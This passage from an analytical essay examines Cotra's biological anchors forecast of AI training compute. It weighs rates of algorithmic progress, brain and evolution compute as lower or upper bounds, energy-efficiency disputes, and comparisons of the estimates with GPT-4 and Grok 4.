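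A saving of 50- to 1,000-fold over about two decades means that the computing needed to play chess at a 1990s standard halved every two to three and a half years, almost exactly the rates Cotra assumed. No halving time describes the improvement at the 2015 standard, because older software could not have reached it with any practical amount of computing. A forecaster in 1995 who correctly predicted the halving time for the 1990s standard would have learned very little from it about when programs would reach the 2015 standard.

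The old programs stop improving because each doubling of computing buys less than the one before. In one series of matches, doubling the number of positions an engine searched added 136 Elo points at the bottom of the range tested and only 79 at the top. Charlie Steiner proposed a rough formula for this, ignoring all constants:

Elo = log(log(compute)) + t

The first term is hardware's contribution, and t is time, which stands for steady improvement in software. If computing grows exponentially, so that compute = e^t, then log(compute) = t and the formula becomes Elo = log(t) + t. The rating rises at a rate of 1/t + 1, where 1/t comes from hardware and 1 from software. Hardware contributes more until t = 1, and by t = 10 it contributes a tenth as much as software. On this formula, a forecaster who measured early would conclude that hardware drives progress, and one who measured late would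 conclude that software does. Steiner added that other problems may behave quite differently from chess.

Carl Shulman pointed out that new algorithms also do badly on old hardware, which suggests that programmers spend much of their effort adapting software to larger machines. Steiner answered that modern Stockfish beats the historical engines with equal resources, except on old machines with too little memory to load it. But Hippke found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more of their strength on slower hardware than classical ones do. Shulman's point may therefore hold better for the methods closest to modern AI, whose advantage depends on having a lot of computing.

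### Where an algorithm stops improving

Vanessa Kosoy pressed Yudkowsky's objection with cases where no steady conversion rate seems plausible. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the classical method of searching through moves in a game, could match AlphaGo with a reasonable amount of extra computing. She also asked whether support vector machines, an older learning method, could match the best image classifiers this way, and whether ELIZA-style chatbots, which reply from hand-written rules, could match GPT-3.

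Mark Xu's account, in which new algorithms mainly extend the range over which more computing helps, was his answer to her. Within the small ranges of the old algorithms, he thinks, old and new perform similarly, perhaps to within a factor of ten in computing. (He says he has no idea whether that particular figure is right.)

Suppose an old method stops improving at 10^20 FLOP and a new one at 10^25, and the new one needs a tenth of the compute for any result the old one can reach. Comparing them below 10^20 FLOP would show a tenfold gain, while comparing them above it would show that the old method can't do the task at all. Both findings would be correct, but neither could be inferred from the other. The chess results fit this pattern.

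Xu still thinks a forecaster can use a steady rate of progress by following the best method available at each date, regardless of when any particular method stops improving.

According to Kosoy, this kind of forecast would work only if researchers found the best algorithm for a given amount of computing soon after that much computing became available, so that ideas were never much of a bottleneck. It would be enough for the algorithm to be the best within some wide class that researchers almost never get outside. The forecaster would also need the smooth relationship between computing and performance that she found suspicious.

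Even if all that holds, she argued, it doesn't support the neural network anchors, which receive most of the weight in Cotra's report. Cotra calculates the compute needed to train a brain-sized network with methods like those of 2020. According to Xu, those methods might stop improving long before networks reach that size. Researchers would then switch to other methods, for which the relationship between model size and training compute could be completely different. In that case, Cotra's calculation would assume a network too large for the method to work.

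This is a more precise form of Yudkowsky's complaint. Even if progress after 2020 were smooth, the starting figure could still be wrong, because Cotra gets it from a formula fitted to one family of methods. If those methods fail at 10^28 FLOP, a 2020 requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is meaningless, and so is any later estimate made by applying a discount to it, even if the discount is correct.

### What people have measured

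By 2026, Cotra's rates of algorithmic progress look too slow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes this to Cotra's reliance on image classifiers. It reports that the apparent speed of progress differs by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by the standards of 2020, and progress at the frontier has been faster.

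The image classifiers improved 1.7-fold a year, compared with the threefold rate that the retrospective takes from Epoch AI. Cotra then lowered her rate to about 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the choice of image classification accounts for about two thirds of the shortfall, and her adjustment accounts for the other third.

The threefold figure is in line with *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). The study collected more than 200 results on two standard tests of predicting text, from models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted equations that separate the effect of larger models and more data from the effect of a later publication date. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction per year, with an interval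 of 1.8 to 5.3, so even the lower end is faster than any of Cotra's rates.

More recent estimates are higher and less certain. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated progress at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. A researcher at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached.

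The next table puts the rates in common units. The row for chess covers the computing used in play, and the others cover training.

| What the rate describes | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions for a transformative model | 1.2 to 1.4 | 2 to 3.5 years |
| Chess at the standard of the 1990s | 1.2 to 1.4 | 2 to 3.5 years |
| Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 | 16 months |
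| Predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| English to French translation, over three years | 3.9 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's estimate of December 2025 | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 5 months |
| AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero, over one year | 8 | 4 months |
| Catching up with existing models | 16 to 60 | 2 to 3 months |

Much of the spread arises because the rows measure different kinds of progress. Catch-up progress should be the fastest, since a team that follows others knows the goal is reachable, can read about some of the methods, and may be able to train its model on the output of a stronger one. The first team to build a transformative model will have none of these advantages, so the catch-up rate is a poor guide to Cotra's requirement. The text-prediction rate is closer to what she needs, although predicting text well is only part of what a transformative model would have to do.

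Even that rate would exhaust Cotra's limits on total improvement, as well as shorten her halving times. At threefold a year, the requirement falls a thousandfold in a little over six years. She allows the medium-horizon anchor only a thousandfold improvement this century, and researchers would reach that limit by about the end of 2026. They would have reached the hundredfold limit on the short-horizon anchor in 2024. Either the gains in predicting text don't carry over to transformative models, or those limits were much too tight.

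### When the gain grows with the size of the model

Dividing a total improvement by the number of years assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with an estimate, based on Ho and colleagues, that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual innovations from small models and measured the loss, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other publications that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold.

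They found much of the rest by training models of different sizes. Transformers improve faster with added compute than LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The advantage is modest in small models and grows with scale. Extrapolated to the largest models, the identified gains total nearly 7,000-fold, mostly from the change from LSTMs to transformers. Progress for small models has been far slower than the usual rates suggest.

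If a new method's error falls faster with compute than an old method's, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured. Suppose the old method's error falls in proportion to C^-a, where C is the compute, and the new method's in proportion to C^-b, with b larger than a. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(b/a), so the saving grows in proportion to C^(b/a - 1). If b is 1.25 times a, every ten-thousandfold increase in compute makes the saving ten times larger. A method that saves tenfold at 10^20 FLOP then saves a hundredfold at 10^24 and about 30,000-fold at 10^34, if the pattern holds that far.

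Suppose that nobody invents anything further, but developers use four times as much compute every year, close to the 3.6-fold growth that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports. The compute saving at the frontier still grows 1.41-fold a year, because each new model is larger than the last. Someone measuring algorithmic progress would report that the compute required halved every two years, even though nobody had invented anything new. If developers stopped building larger models, this progress would stop too. Cotra's model multiplies hardware, spending and algorithms as separate factors, so it cannot represent a gain that depends on two of them together.

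This also makes large improvements hard to test with little compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* sorts innovations by whether they depend on having a lot of compute. It looks for innovations in successive versions of well-known models, because an idea developers keep using is probably a real improvement, and tests some of them experimentally. The compute available for these experiments was enough to test one component of the transformer but not a full mixture-of-experts design. Small experiments can therefore miss the improvements that matter most in large models.

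The study by Gundlach and colleagues partly supports both sides of the dispute. Most of the gain they traced came from one change of design, as Yudkowsky would expect, and the smooth rate over those years is partly an average that hides this change. Yet the change occurred within deep learning, and researchers can still express its benefit as a multiple of compute at any given scale. That benefit depends on scale, which complicates Cotra's estimate. Her requirement is around 10^34 FLOP, and a later method that scales better could save far more compute there than measurements on existing models would suggest. A yearly rate could therefore be accurate for every model trained so far and still make her estimate several orders of magnitude too high.

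### Has the method changed since 2020?

Yudkowsky expected that something would eventually make the calculation obsolete. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that nothing had done so by early 2026. Performance had continued to follow the measured relationships with compute, and improvements in technique could still sensibly be described as multiples of compute. The retrospective finds one notable break since the report. In about 2024, developers began having models spend much more compute working through a problem before answering, which lengthened the tasks that models could complete. The retrospective considers this break too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind, although it moved compute from training towards inference.

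*Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI will emerge suddenly, in a world that isn't prepared for it. Measured rates of progress can't confirm or refute this, because they describe only methods that already exist. Six years of steady progress within deep learning lower the chance of a sudden change in any one year, but they are weak evidence about the next twenty years.

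Yudkowsky's forecast also never required a new method by 2026. He thought a heavily researched field would have ample time for major changes by 2050, so if AGI took that long, people would probably build it in some other way. If it came within a few years, it might well come from methods like those of 2021, and Cotra's estimate would be too high for a different reason. The retrospective credits him with this argument and takes the view that deep learning is now paying off sooner than Cotra expected. If so, he would be right that her estimate was too high, but the different approach he predicted would not be the reason.

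## Do the estimates set an upper or a lower bound?

An estimate that is a poor median can still be a useful bound. Yudkowsky denies that the brain's computation is a lower bound and, with much less confidence, that Cotra's figures are an upper bound.

### Could a mind run on less computation than a brain uses?

Yudkowsky says in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that someone who really knew what they were doing could match a human mind with fewer FLOP/s than the brain puts to good use. He thinks several independent lines of reasoning support this conclusion, including one based on chips' advantage in serial computation.

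Chips are also exact. A precise machine can easily imitate a noisy one by adding random numbers to its results. The usual way to get precision from noisy parts is to average many of them, but random errors shrink only with the square root of the number averaged, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many parts. Yudkowsky allows that neurons could add 16-bit numbers exactly, and more efficiently than a person doing mental arithmetic, but they would still need more synapses than a chip needs transistors. How much computing this saves depends on how much of thinking requires exact values. Engineers often run trained neural networks with numbers of eight bits or fewer, which suggests that those networks, at least, gain little from precision.

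Yudkowsky also thinks evolution has had too little time to refine general intelligence. ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, may waste almost no energy, but evolution has had over 1.5 billion years to refine it, and all metabolism depends on it. He is sure that the brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum, even without counting the advantages of fast steps and exact arithmetic.

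Commenters disagreed about how recent that software is. One said evolution has had about 100,000 years to refine the human brain. Jacob Cannell, who had raised the example of DNA copying, replied that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and that its general architecture, shared by all mammals, is about 100 million years old. If he is right, evolution has had a thousand times longer than the first commenter said to remove waste from most of what the brain does, though not from whatever is specifically human.

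Yudkowsky would not find it very strange if changes inside neurons, such as those that strengthen connections when memories form, turned out to involve a lot of computation that nobody had counted, but he would find it bizarre if the brain turned out to use nearly the most efficient algorithm possible for general intelligence. The uncounted computation would raise the estimate of what a brain does, but it would not raise the minimum that a machine needs unless the brain's algorithm were also nearly that efficient.

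These arguments make it likely that the true minimum is below the brain's rate, so a forecaster can't treat the brain estimate as a permanent floor. But Yudkowsky's claim is about a builder who knows how minds work, and nobody in 2020 did. Running the first AGI could therefore require far more computation per second than the brain performs, even if later designs require less. Whether the brain estimate is a floor for the first AGI depends on how much its builders know.

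### How close brains come to the limits of physics

Cannell disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about energy. Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain computes half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. Cannell replied that the usual limit, Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, applies only to a device that makes errors half the time or takes forever, so useful devices need more energy. By his estimate, the voltage in a neuron swings by only about three times the thermal noise, compared with about thirty times in digital chips. He also argued that a synapse does something like multiplying two quantities, which takes far more energy than flipping a switch. He estimated that at eight bits of precision this takes 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

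Yudkowsky answered that a well-designed computer shouldn't need 100,000 times the minimum energy per bit for an imprecise multiplication. Neurons send a signal by pumping thousands of ions across a membrane. They may use close to the least energy possible for pumping those ions, but an engineer could avoid pumping ions altogether by sending one or two photons down an optical fibre.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell applied Landauer's limit to every small component of a computer, including short stretches of wire. He concluded that the brain is at or near the best achievable trade-off between energy, speed and size, and that AGI would therefore use computation and data much as a brain does.

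Critics disputed the physics. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that a computer can recover part of the energy that represents a bit when it erases the bit, so making bits reliable need not multiply the energy used. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to use analogue signals. Cannell's figure for an eight-bit multiplication was about 6,000 electronvolts, but the theoretical minimum for a digital one is below 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive coasting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy.

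Cannell replied that he had meant the limits for conventional computers, which don't recover that energy, and that almost nobody is working on computers that do. He agreed that he should have specified conventional computers every time. His claim is therefore about what engineers can build in the foreseeable future. It may be true, but it is much weaker than a claim about thermodynamics.

The dispute led to a contest with prizes for the best technical criticism. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* names four winners and reproduces one winner's counterexample, a 100-metre coaxial cable. The winner calculated that the cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, around 200 times less than the minimum Cannell had proposed for wires. Cannell replied that such cables are far too thick to be relevant to wiring in chips and brains. The organiser, a self-described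 layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, came away much more sceptical of them.

Even if Cannell were entirely right about energy, the brain's FLOP/s would not be a lower bound on what AGI requires, because energy per operation doesn't determine how many operations a result takes. As one commenter pointed out, a pocket calculator may use more energy per switching event than a brain uses per spike, yet still multiply two four-digit numbers with less energy overall because it needs so few events. According to a comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Carlsmith was careful on this point and did not try to compare how much computation brains and chips perform.

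Cannell argues that the two quantities are connected. By his count, the brain gets by on about 10^14 switching events a second, and each uses scarce energy. A brain that is nearly optimal in its use of energy, given its structure, should therefore also be nearly optimal in how much intelligence it gets from each event. Natural selection certainly favoured saving energy. But by adding "given its structure", Cannell concedes most of Yudkowsky's point, which is that other structures would do better. Cannell himself calls his argument about software "softer", and his main support for it is that he correctly predicted the success of simply scaling up neural networks. A critic objected that his details about algorithms are mostly about vision, which is one of the oldest things brains do.

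Energy is also unlikely to limit the builders of AGI. One contributor to *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* thought no other conclusion depended on the brain's energy efficiency, even if a machine with human-level performance drew a thousand times as much power as a brain. Such a machine would draw 20 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, less than the wage of almost any skilled worker.

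### A ceiling on the requirement

The case for an upper bound is simpler. If a known method would produce a transformative model with X FLOP, the requirement is at most X, even if people later find methods that need less compute. The probability that the requirement is at most X is therefore at least as high as the probability that the method would work with that much compute. The argument holds even if nobody ever uses the method.

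Karnofsky defends Cotra's work in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agrees with most of the specific weaknesses that sceptics had raised with him. Cotra's calculation treats transformative AI as the product of brute-force trial and error on very long tasks, and he thinks people are unlikely to build it that way. He expects many narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become more general, without any single decisive training run. He contrasts the calculation with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, so her result can't identify the most likely date, but Karnofsky thinks it can still show which dates would be surprising.

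In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky objects to what the essay has an imaginary Open Philanthropy say. That character calls it "a key assumption" of the report that AGI will come from gradient descent, and later says the field has found the paradigm that will very likely produce AGI. Karnofsky quotes a passage in which Cotra says nearly the opposite. She writes that by the time a particular route becomes affordable, someone may well have reached transformative AI by that route or any cheaper one, including one unrelated to current machine learning. If so, her probabilities for each date are probably too low.

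Karnofsky is right that the essay misdescribes the report here. But Cotra also lists sources of error in the opposite direction, such as missing datasets or slow testing, and decides to treat her result as "a rough central estimate", neither especially cautious nor especially aggressive. Yudkowsky's complaint that she has no good reason for her median still applies to that decision. Someone who uses the report only as a bound, as Karnofsky does, can avoid the complaint but can conclude less from the report.

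Karnofsky's own probabilities show how loose the bound is. He says that by 2060 developers should be able to afford most of the enormous training runs in the report, and that he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most topics he would translate that into a probability of 60 to 65%, but here he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such a claim carries a burden of proof. By 2100 developers should be able to afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. Cotra gives a 90% chance that this would be enough, but Karnofsky puts the probability of transformative AI by then at no more than two in three. Most of the difference has to come from caution and from obstacles other than computing. In particular, Karnofsky says developers may find it prohibitively hard to set up training in which a model gets a huge number of tries at the tasks that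 matter.

An upper bound on the computation AGI requires sets an upper bound on its arrival date only if data, training environments and skilled people are available by the time the computing is. Cotra defines the 2020 requirement so that her imaginary team can buy data and low-skilled labour, which removes part of this problem by assumption.

### A network that might never get there

The imaginary Open Philanthropy makes the same argument to Yudkowsky, asking how the calculation can be uninformative if it provides at least a soft upper bound. He answers that the bound assumes the imagined network can reach human intelligence at all, an assumption he considers "not only tentative but probably false".

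He suspects that if somebody took the exact architecture of GPT-3, scaled it up to what Cotra calculates as human size and trained it with the gradient descent of 2021, its improvement would mostly level off not far beyond GPT-3. It would perform about as well as he expected GPT-4 to, but not much better. If he is right, no value of X is large enough for that architecture, because adding computation to a method that has levelled off below human ability will never produce human ability. He says somebody should have told Moravec the same thing, because Moravec assumed that a certain amount of computing would produce a mind.

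The objection goes to the right place, because the ceiling is only as reliable as the belief that the method works. However, Yudkowsky's guess is about a narrower target than the one Karnofsky defends. Karnofsky doesn't think the exact GPT architecture would produce transformative AI either. He thinks that something not too far from it would be a strong contender, given enough computing and decades in which to invent new methods and training environments. Cotra's definition also gives the team a few years to change the design. The exact GPT-3 recipe could therefore level off just where Yudkowsky expected without breaking the bound, provided that a modest change to the recipe let progress continue. His guess counts heavily against the bound only if no nearby design does better. (Developers have gone well beyond GPT-4 since 2023, though with changes to both the architecture and the training.)

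Yudkowsky calls the claim tentative and probably false, while Karnofsky calls his slightly modified version tentative and probably true. They disagree here about how capable neural networks can become, a factual question that biology does little to settle.

### Can an estimate be too high without being a ceiling?

In his dialogue, Yudkowsky says the report's estimate is predictably too high, because people will find methods that need less computation. He also says it isn't a soft upper bound, because the method it describes may not work. The dialogue's imaginary Open Philanthropy raises a strong objection, which is that he must choose between these claims. If the method would probably work with roughly the estimated amount of computation, then the estimate is a soft upper bound, and more efficient methods make it too high. But if ignorance of how to build AI could push the requirement far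 above the estimate, then nobody can predict that the estimate is too high.

Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and restates his view as two separate claims. He says the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, is very little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. He also thinks, based on his own model of the world, that the report's dates are too late.

The two claims are consistent, because an estimate can be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive and still be too late. But to know that it is too late, a person needs other evidence about the timing. Yudkowsky doesn't set out his model in the essay. He says he has never tried to come up with a median year, and admits only that his behaviour seems to imply one well before 2050. Readers therefore can't check the second claim as they can check Cotra's arithmetic.

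Yudkowsky may have conceded more than he had to. He could have held that the estimate is probably too high without accepting it as an upper bound with 90% confidence. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the imagined method would work with the stated amount of computing, in which case the requirement is at or below the estimate. Suppose also that if the method fails, the requirement is equally likely to be above or below the estimate. The probability that the requirement is no higher than the estimate is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. But he could not have held this position while calling the estimate uninformative, since someone who moves from complete ignorance to 70% has learned something.

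The concession also weakens his argument that knowledge only accumulates, because that argument has to start from a method known to work. The argument is convincing for evolution, which has worked at least once, but for a brain-sized network trained by gradient descent it depends on the assumption that Yudkowsky calls probably false.

One commenter on the essay thought the report was valuable even if Yudkowsky was right, because many well-informed people mistakenly treat the computation done by a brain, or by evolution, as a lower bound on what AGI needs. They guess that this much computation is very far off, so they expect AGI after 2100. A careful calculation that uses the same quantities as soft upper bounds, and shows that they will be affordable much sooner, gives those people a reason to take earlier dates seriously. People who never thought of the quantities as lower bounds learn much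 less from it.

### Evolution as a ceiling

Evolution is known to have produced general intelligence, so the computing it did looks like a better upper bound than an estimate based on a network that nobody has trained. Adam Shimi thought this idea made sense and that Yudkowsky would accept it, but he added a complication. Evolution searched among organisms, while researchers search among programs and ideas, so a bound on one search is informative about the other only if someone can describe both in the same terms. They would then still have to convert the amount of searching into an amount of computing.

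Vanessa Kosoy thought an upper bound would follow if researchers quickly find the best algorithm for whatever computing they have, an assumption that a steady rate of progress also needs. They should then match biology by the time they have as much computing as biology used, and sooner if biology's algorithm was poor, unless evolution could discover kinds of algorithms that researchers can't. She also asked which biological quantity is supposed to be the bound. Computers passed Moravec's figure for the brain in about 2008, by Yudkowsky's account, and human-level AI did not follow.

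The obvious upper bound from evolution is Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, but that figure leaves out the animals' environment. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* collects criticisms of the figure and develops a different upper bound, based on all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun. Ege Erdil had converted that energy into computation at the Landauer limit. Hardly anything in nature is that efficient, so the post also proposes converting it at the brain's efficiency.

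The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, which comes to roughly 3 × 10^33 joules over 600 million years. At the Landauer limit, that is enough energy to erase about 10^54 bits. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, the same energy would support about 10^47 FLOP, a million times Cotra's figure.

Sunlight drives weather, plants and nearly everything else that animals encounter, so this total seems to include the environment, but it may still be too low to be an upper bound. Simulating a physical process can take far more operations than the process's own energy could power. The molecular simulation in Carlsmith's survey, for example, takes about 40 million times more operations per second than the thermodynamic limit for the brain. The solar figure is an upper bound only if engineers can drastically simplify the environment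 without losing whatever made intelligence useful. They can probably simplify it a great deal, since animals don't respond to individual molecules of sea water, but nobody has shown how much.

Evolution may also have been lucky, and we could not find out from a more accurate count of its computation. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so every observer will find that evolution succeeded on their planet, whether intelligence arises on half of all Earth-like planets or on one in a billion. If p is the chance that a run of evolution succeeds, engineers who repeated whole runs would need 1/p of them on average. With 10^41 FLOP per run and a one-in-a-billion chance of success, the expected total is 10^50 FLOP.

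Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this selection effect in 2012 and found that its strength depends on unsettled questions about how people should reason from their own existence. Suppose there are 10^12 suitable planets. If intelligence evolves on one in ten, there are 10^11 civilisations, and if it evolves on one in a billion, there are a thousand. Some philosophers hold that your existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers. They would favour the one-in-ten theory by a factor of 10^8, which more than cancels the worry about luck. Others hold that you should reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. You are then equally likely to find intelligence in your own past on either theory, so finding it is no evidence about p.

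Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that the selection effect distorts less. Observers must find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not necessarily in other branches of the tree of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain, so octopuses evolved their problem-solving ability separately from humans. Crows also evolved theirs separately from apes. If such abilities took extraordinary luck, we wouldn't expect them to evolve several times on one planet. The timing of major steps in the history of life gives some further evidence. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that this evidence answers the objection either wholly or moderately, depending on which theory of observer selection is right. Repeated evolution provides no evidence about steps that happened only once, and human language and technology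 are the obvious candidates for such steps.

Unlike evolution, engineers could also save their progress. Suppose success required three unlikely steps, each with a chance of one in a thousand. Restarting from the beginning after every failure would take about a billion complete runs. If engineers instead saved the state of the simulation after each step, they would need about a thousand tries per step. If each step takes up a third of the history, that adds up to about a thousand complete runs, or 10^44 FLOP. The difficulty is that engineers would have to recognise when a step had happened, for example by telling which simulated worms were on the way to greater intelligence.

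Cotra's 10% probability that AGI requires more computing than the evolution anchor seems reasonable given these gaps in the upper bound, though a reader who takes the selection effect seriously could defend the 25% that she also considers acceptable. Either way, the bound is so high that it rules out few views that people hold. People who expect AGI to need more than 10^41 FLOP usually do so because they doubt that the field's main problem is a lack of computing.

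### Ceilings that start from machines

A forecaster can use the same logic without starting from biology, by describing something people know how to build and asking whether it would be enough. Kokotajlo did this in the thought experiment "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", where an OOM is an order of magnitude. He supposes that the AI projects of 2020 suddenly get a trillion times more computing power. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so they could now do training runs of around 10^35 FLOP.

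He then imagines what they might do with it. One project, OmegaStar, trains a vastly larger version of the game-playing system AlphaStar on a huge range of games. Another, Skunkworks, runs detailed engineering simulations to test vast numbers of designs. Other projects enlarge GPT-3, run artificial evolution, or build networks that copy data from brain scans. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo challenged anyone who thought 10^35 FLOP very probably wouldn't be enough. He asked them to say what would stop all of these projects, and all their easy variations, from transforming the world.

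The challenge is fair, because the upper bound holds if even one project succeeds. The chance of at least one success would be 83% if each of the five had a 30% chance and their outcomes were independent, but they are not independent. Kosoy doubted that modern algorithms in a brain-sized network would perform like a brain, and if she is right, the giant GPT and OmegaStar could fail for the same reason. The evolution project has a million times less computation than Cotra thinks evolution used. Skunkworks is the most independent of the five, but it is harder to say whether it would count as AGI.

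Kokotajlo's method also relies on biology more than it appears to, since brain size is part of the reason to think some of the projects would work. Its advantage is that readers can argue about specific machines. Karnofsky cites it for the intuition that people will eventually be "swimming in compute", with so much available that it would be strange if nobody found a way to use it.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, replaces the imagined projects with a measurement. A language model predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, and its average error has two parts. One comes from the unpredictability of human writing, and no model can remove it. The other, e, measures how far the model's predictions are from the best possible ones. The smaller e is, the harder it is for a judge to tell the model's writing from a person's. An ideal judge gains e units of evidence per token on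 average, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about ln(100)/e, or 4.6/e, tokens. That is about 460 tokens, less than a page, if e is 0.01, and 4,600 tokens, about the length of a short scientific paper, if e is 0.001.

If a judge can't distinguish a model's full papers from a scientist's, the model should be able to do much of a scientist's work. Scaling laws describe how e falls as training compute grows, so we can extrapolate them to estimate the compute a model needs to stay indistinguishable over any chosen length. This estimate is an upper bound because another method may need less compute, and because a model may do useful research even if judges can easily recognise it as a machine. Human judges are also much less perceptive than ideal ones, so Epoch AI adjusts the requirement downward.

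The answer is very sensitive to these choices. If e falls in proportion to compute raised to the power -0.15, close to what DeepMind's Chinchilla measurements imply, then making e ten times smaller takes about five million times more compute. Requiring a transformative model to sustain its performance over ten times as much text therefore raises the upper bound by almost seven orders of magnitude. A tenfold change in the adjustment for human judges has the same effect. This shift is as large as the gap between Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors, which also differ in how long a task the model must learn.

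Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because the extrapolation assumes that the curve continues for many orders of magnitude beyond any model yet trained. The scaling laws do make a more definite claim than a comparison with brains, since each larger model tests the curve a little further. But they measure how well models predict text, and a model could keep improving at that without acquiring an ability that people seldom write down. Since 2024, models have also improved by working through problems before answering, which doesn't require their writing to become any harder to tell from a person's. If such gains continue, the first transformative model could need far less compute than the Direct Approach's upper bound, which would be correct but of little use for predicting the amount needed.

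## How do the estimates compare with the models built since 2020?

OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, the leading language model when Cotra finished her report. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026. Grok 4's total is roughly 1,700 times GPT-3's, equivalent to 4.4-fold growth a year.

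| Quantity | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 1,700 times less |
| A brain's first 32 years | 10^24 | 500 times less |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 25 times less |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | |
| Lifetime anchor, adjusted median | 10^28 | 20 times more |
| Short-horizon median | 10^31 | 20,000 times more |
| Genome median | 3 × 10^33 | 6 million times more |
| Medium-horizon median | 3 × 10^34 | 60 million times more |
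| Long-horizon median | 10^38 | 200 billion times more |
| Evolution median | 10^41 | 200 trillion times more |

GPT-4 and Grok 4 both took far more computation to train than a brain performs while growing up, and neither was transformative. If 10^15 FLOP/s is about right for the brain, their training methods used computation much less effectively than a child does. Cotra allowed for this by adjusting the raw lifetime figure upwards. Before she discounted amounts of computing that companies could already afford, her adjusted median was 10^27 FLOP, only twice Grok 4's total.

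When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI may infer the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This assumes the usual relationship between compute and performance, so it will overestimate the compute used for a model whose developers found a more efficient method. An error of a factor of two or three hardly matters on a scale that spans many orders of magnitude. Developers may also have trained larger models since Grok 4 without revealing enough for anyone to estimate the training compute.

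### How much 2020 computing is Grok 4 worth?

The anchors assume the methods available around 2020, but xAI had about five more years of discoveries to use. Putting Grok 4 on Cotra's scale therefore means multiplying its 5 × 10^26 FLOP by the gain from better algorithms over those years. The next table shows the results for a halving time of 2.5 years, which is typical of her report, and for two faster rates estimated by Epoch AI.

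| Algorithmic progress | Gain over five years | Grok 4 in 2020 FLOP | Short-horizon median is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 2.5 years | 4-fold | 2 × 10^27 | 5,000 times |
| 3-fold a year | 243-fold | 10^29 | 80 times |
| 6-fold a year | 7,776-fold | 4 × 10^30 | 2.6 times |

At the slowest rate, Grok 4 hasn't reached the adjusted lifetime median. At the fastest, it is close to the short-horizon median, so nearly half of that anchor's probability would lie below Grok 4. Depending on the rate, current systems are either thousands of times too small for the report's main range or just entering it.

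Nobody knows the rate well enough to choose. The sixfold estimate came with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. At 50-fold a year, Grok 4 would be worth 1.6 × 10^35 FLOP, more than the medium-horizon median, and with no progress it would be worth the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that xAI used. Those two figures differ by eight and a half orders of magnitude. Over five years, even a rate that is wrong by a factor of two makes the answer wrong by a factor of 32.

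The converted number is also hard to interpret. A value of 10^29 implies that the methods of 2020 could have matched Grok 4 with that much compute, and nobody has tried anything like it. If those methods would have stopped improving before they reached Grok 4's level, no amount of compute would have been enough. The rates used in the conversion come mostly from tests of predicting text. Those tests don't measure the gains from practice on problems and from long reasoning before answering, which account for a good deal of recent models' ability.

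The table probably also includes too many years of progress for Grok 4. Cotra's 2020 requirement assumes that her imaginary team has two to five years to devise better methods, so it already includes the methods such a team would have had between 2022 and 2025. If the team had learned as fast as the whole field did, only zero to three years of progress would be left to add. Three years of progress at threefold a year gives about 10^28 FLOP, and at sixfold a year about 10^29. A team the size of AlphaGo's would presumably have learned more slowly than the whole field, so the right figure is somewhere between these and the ones in the table.

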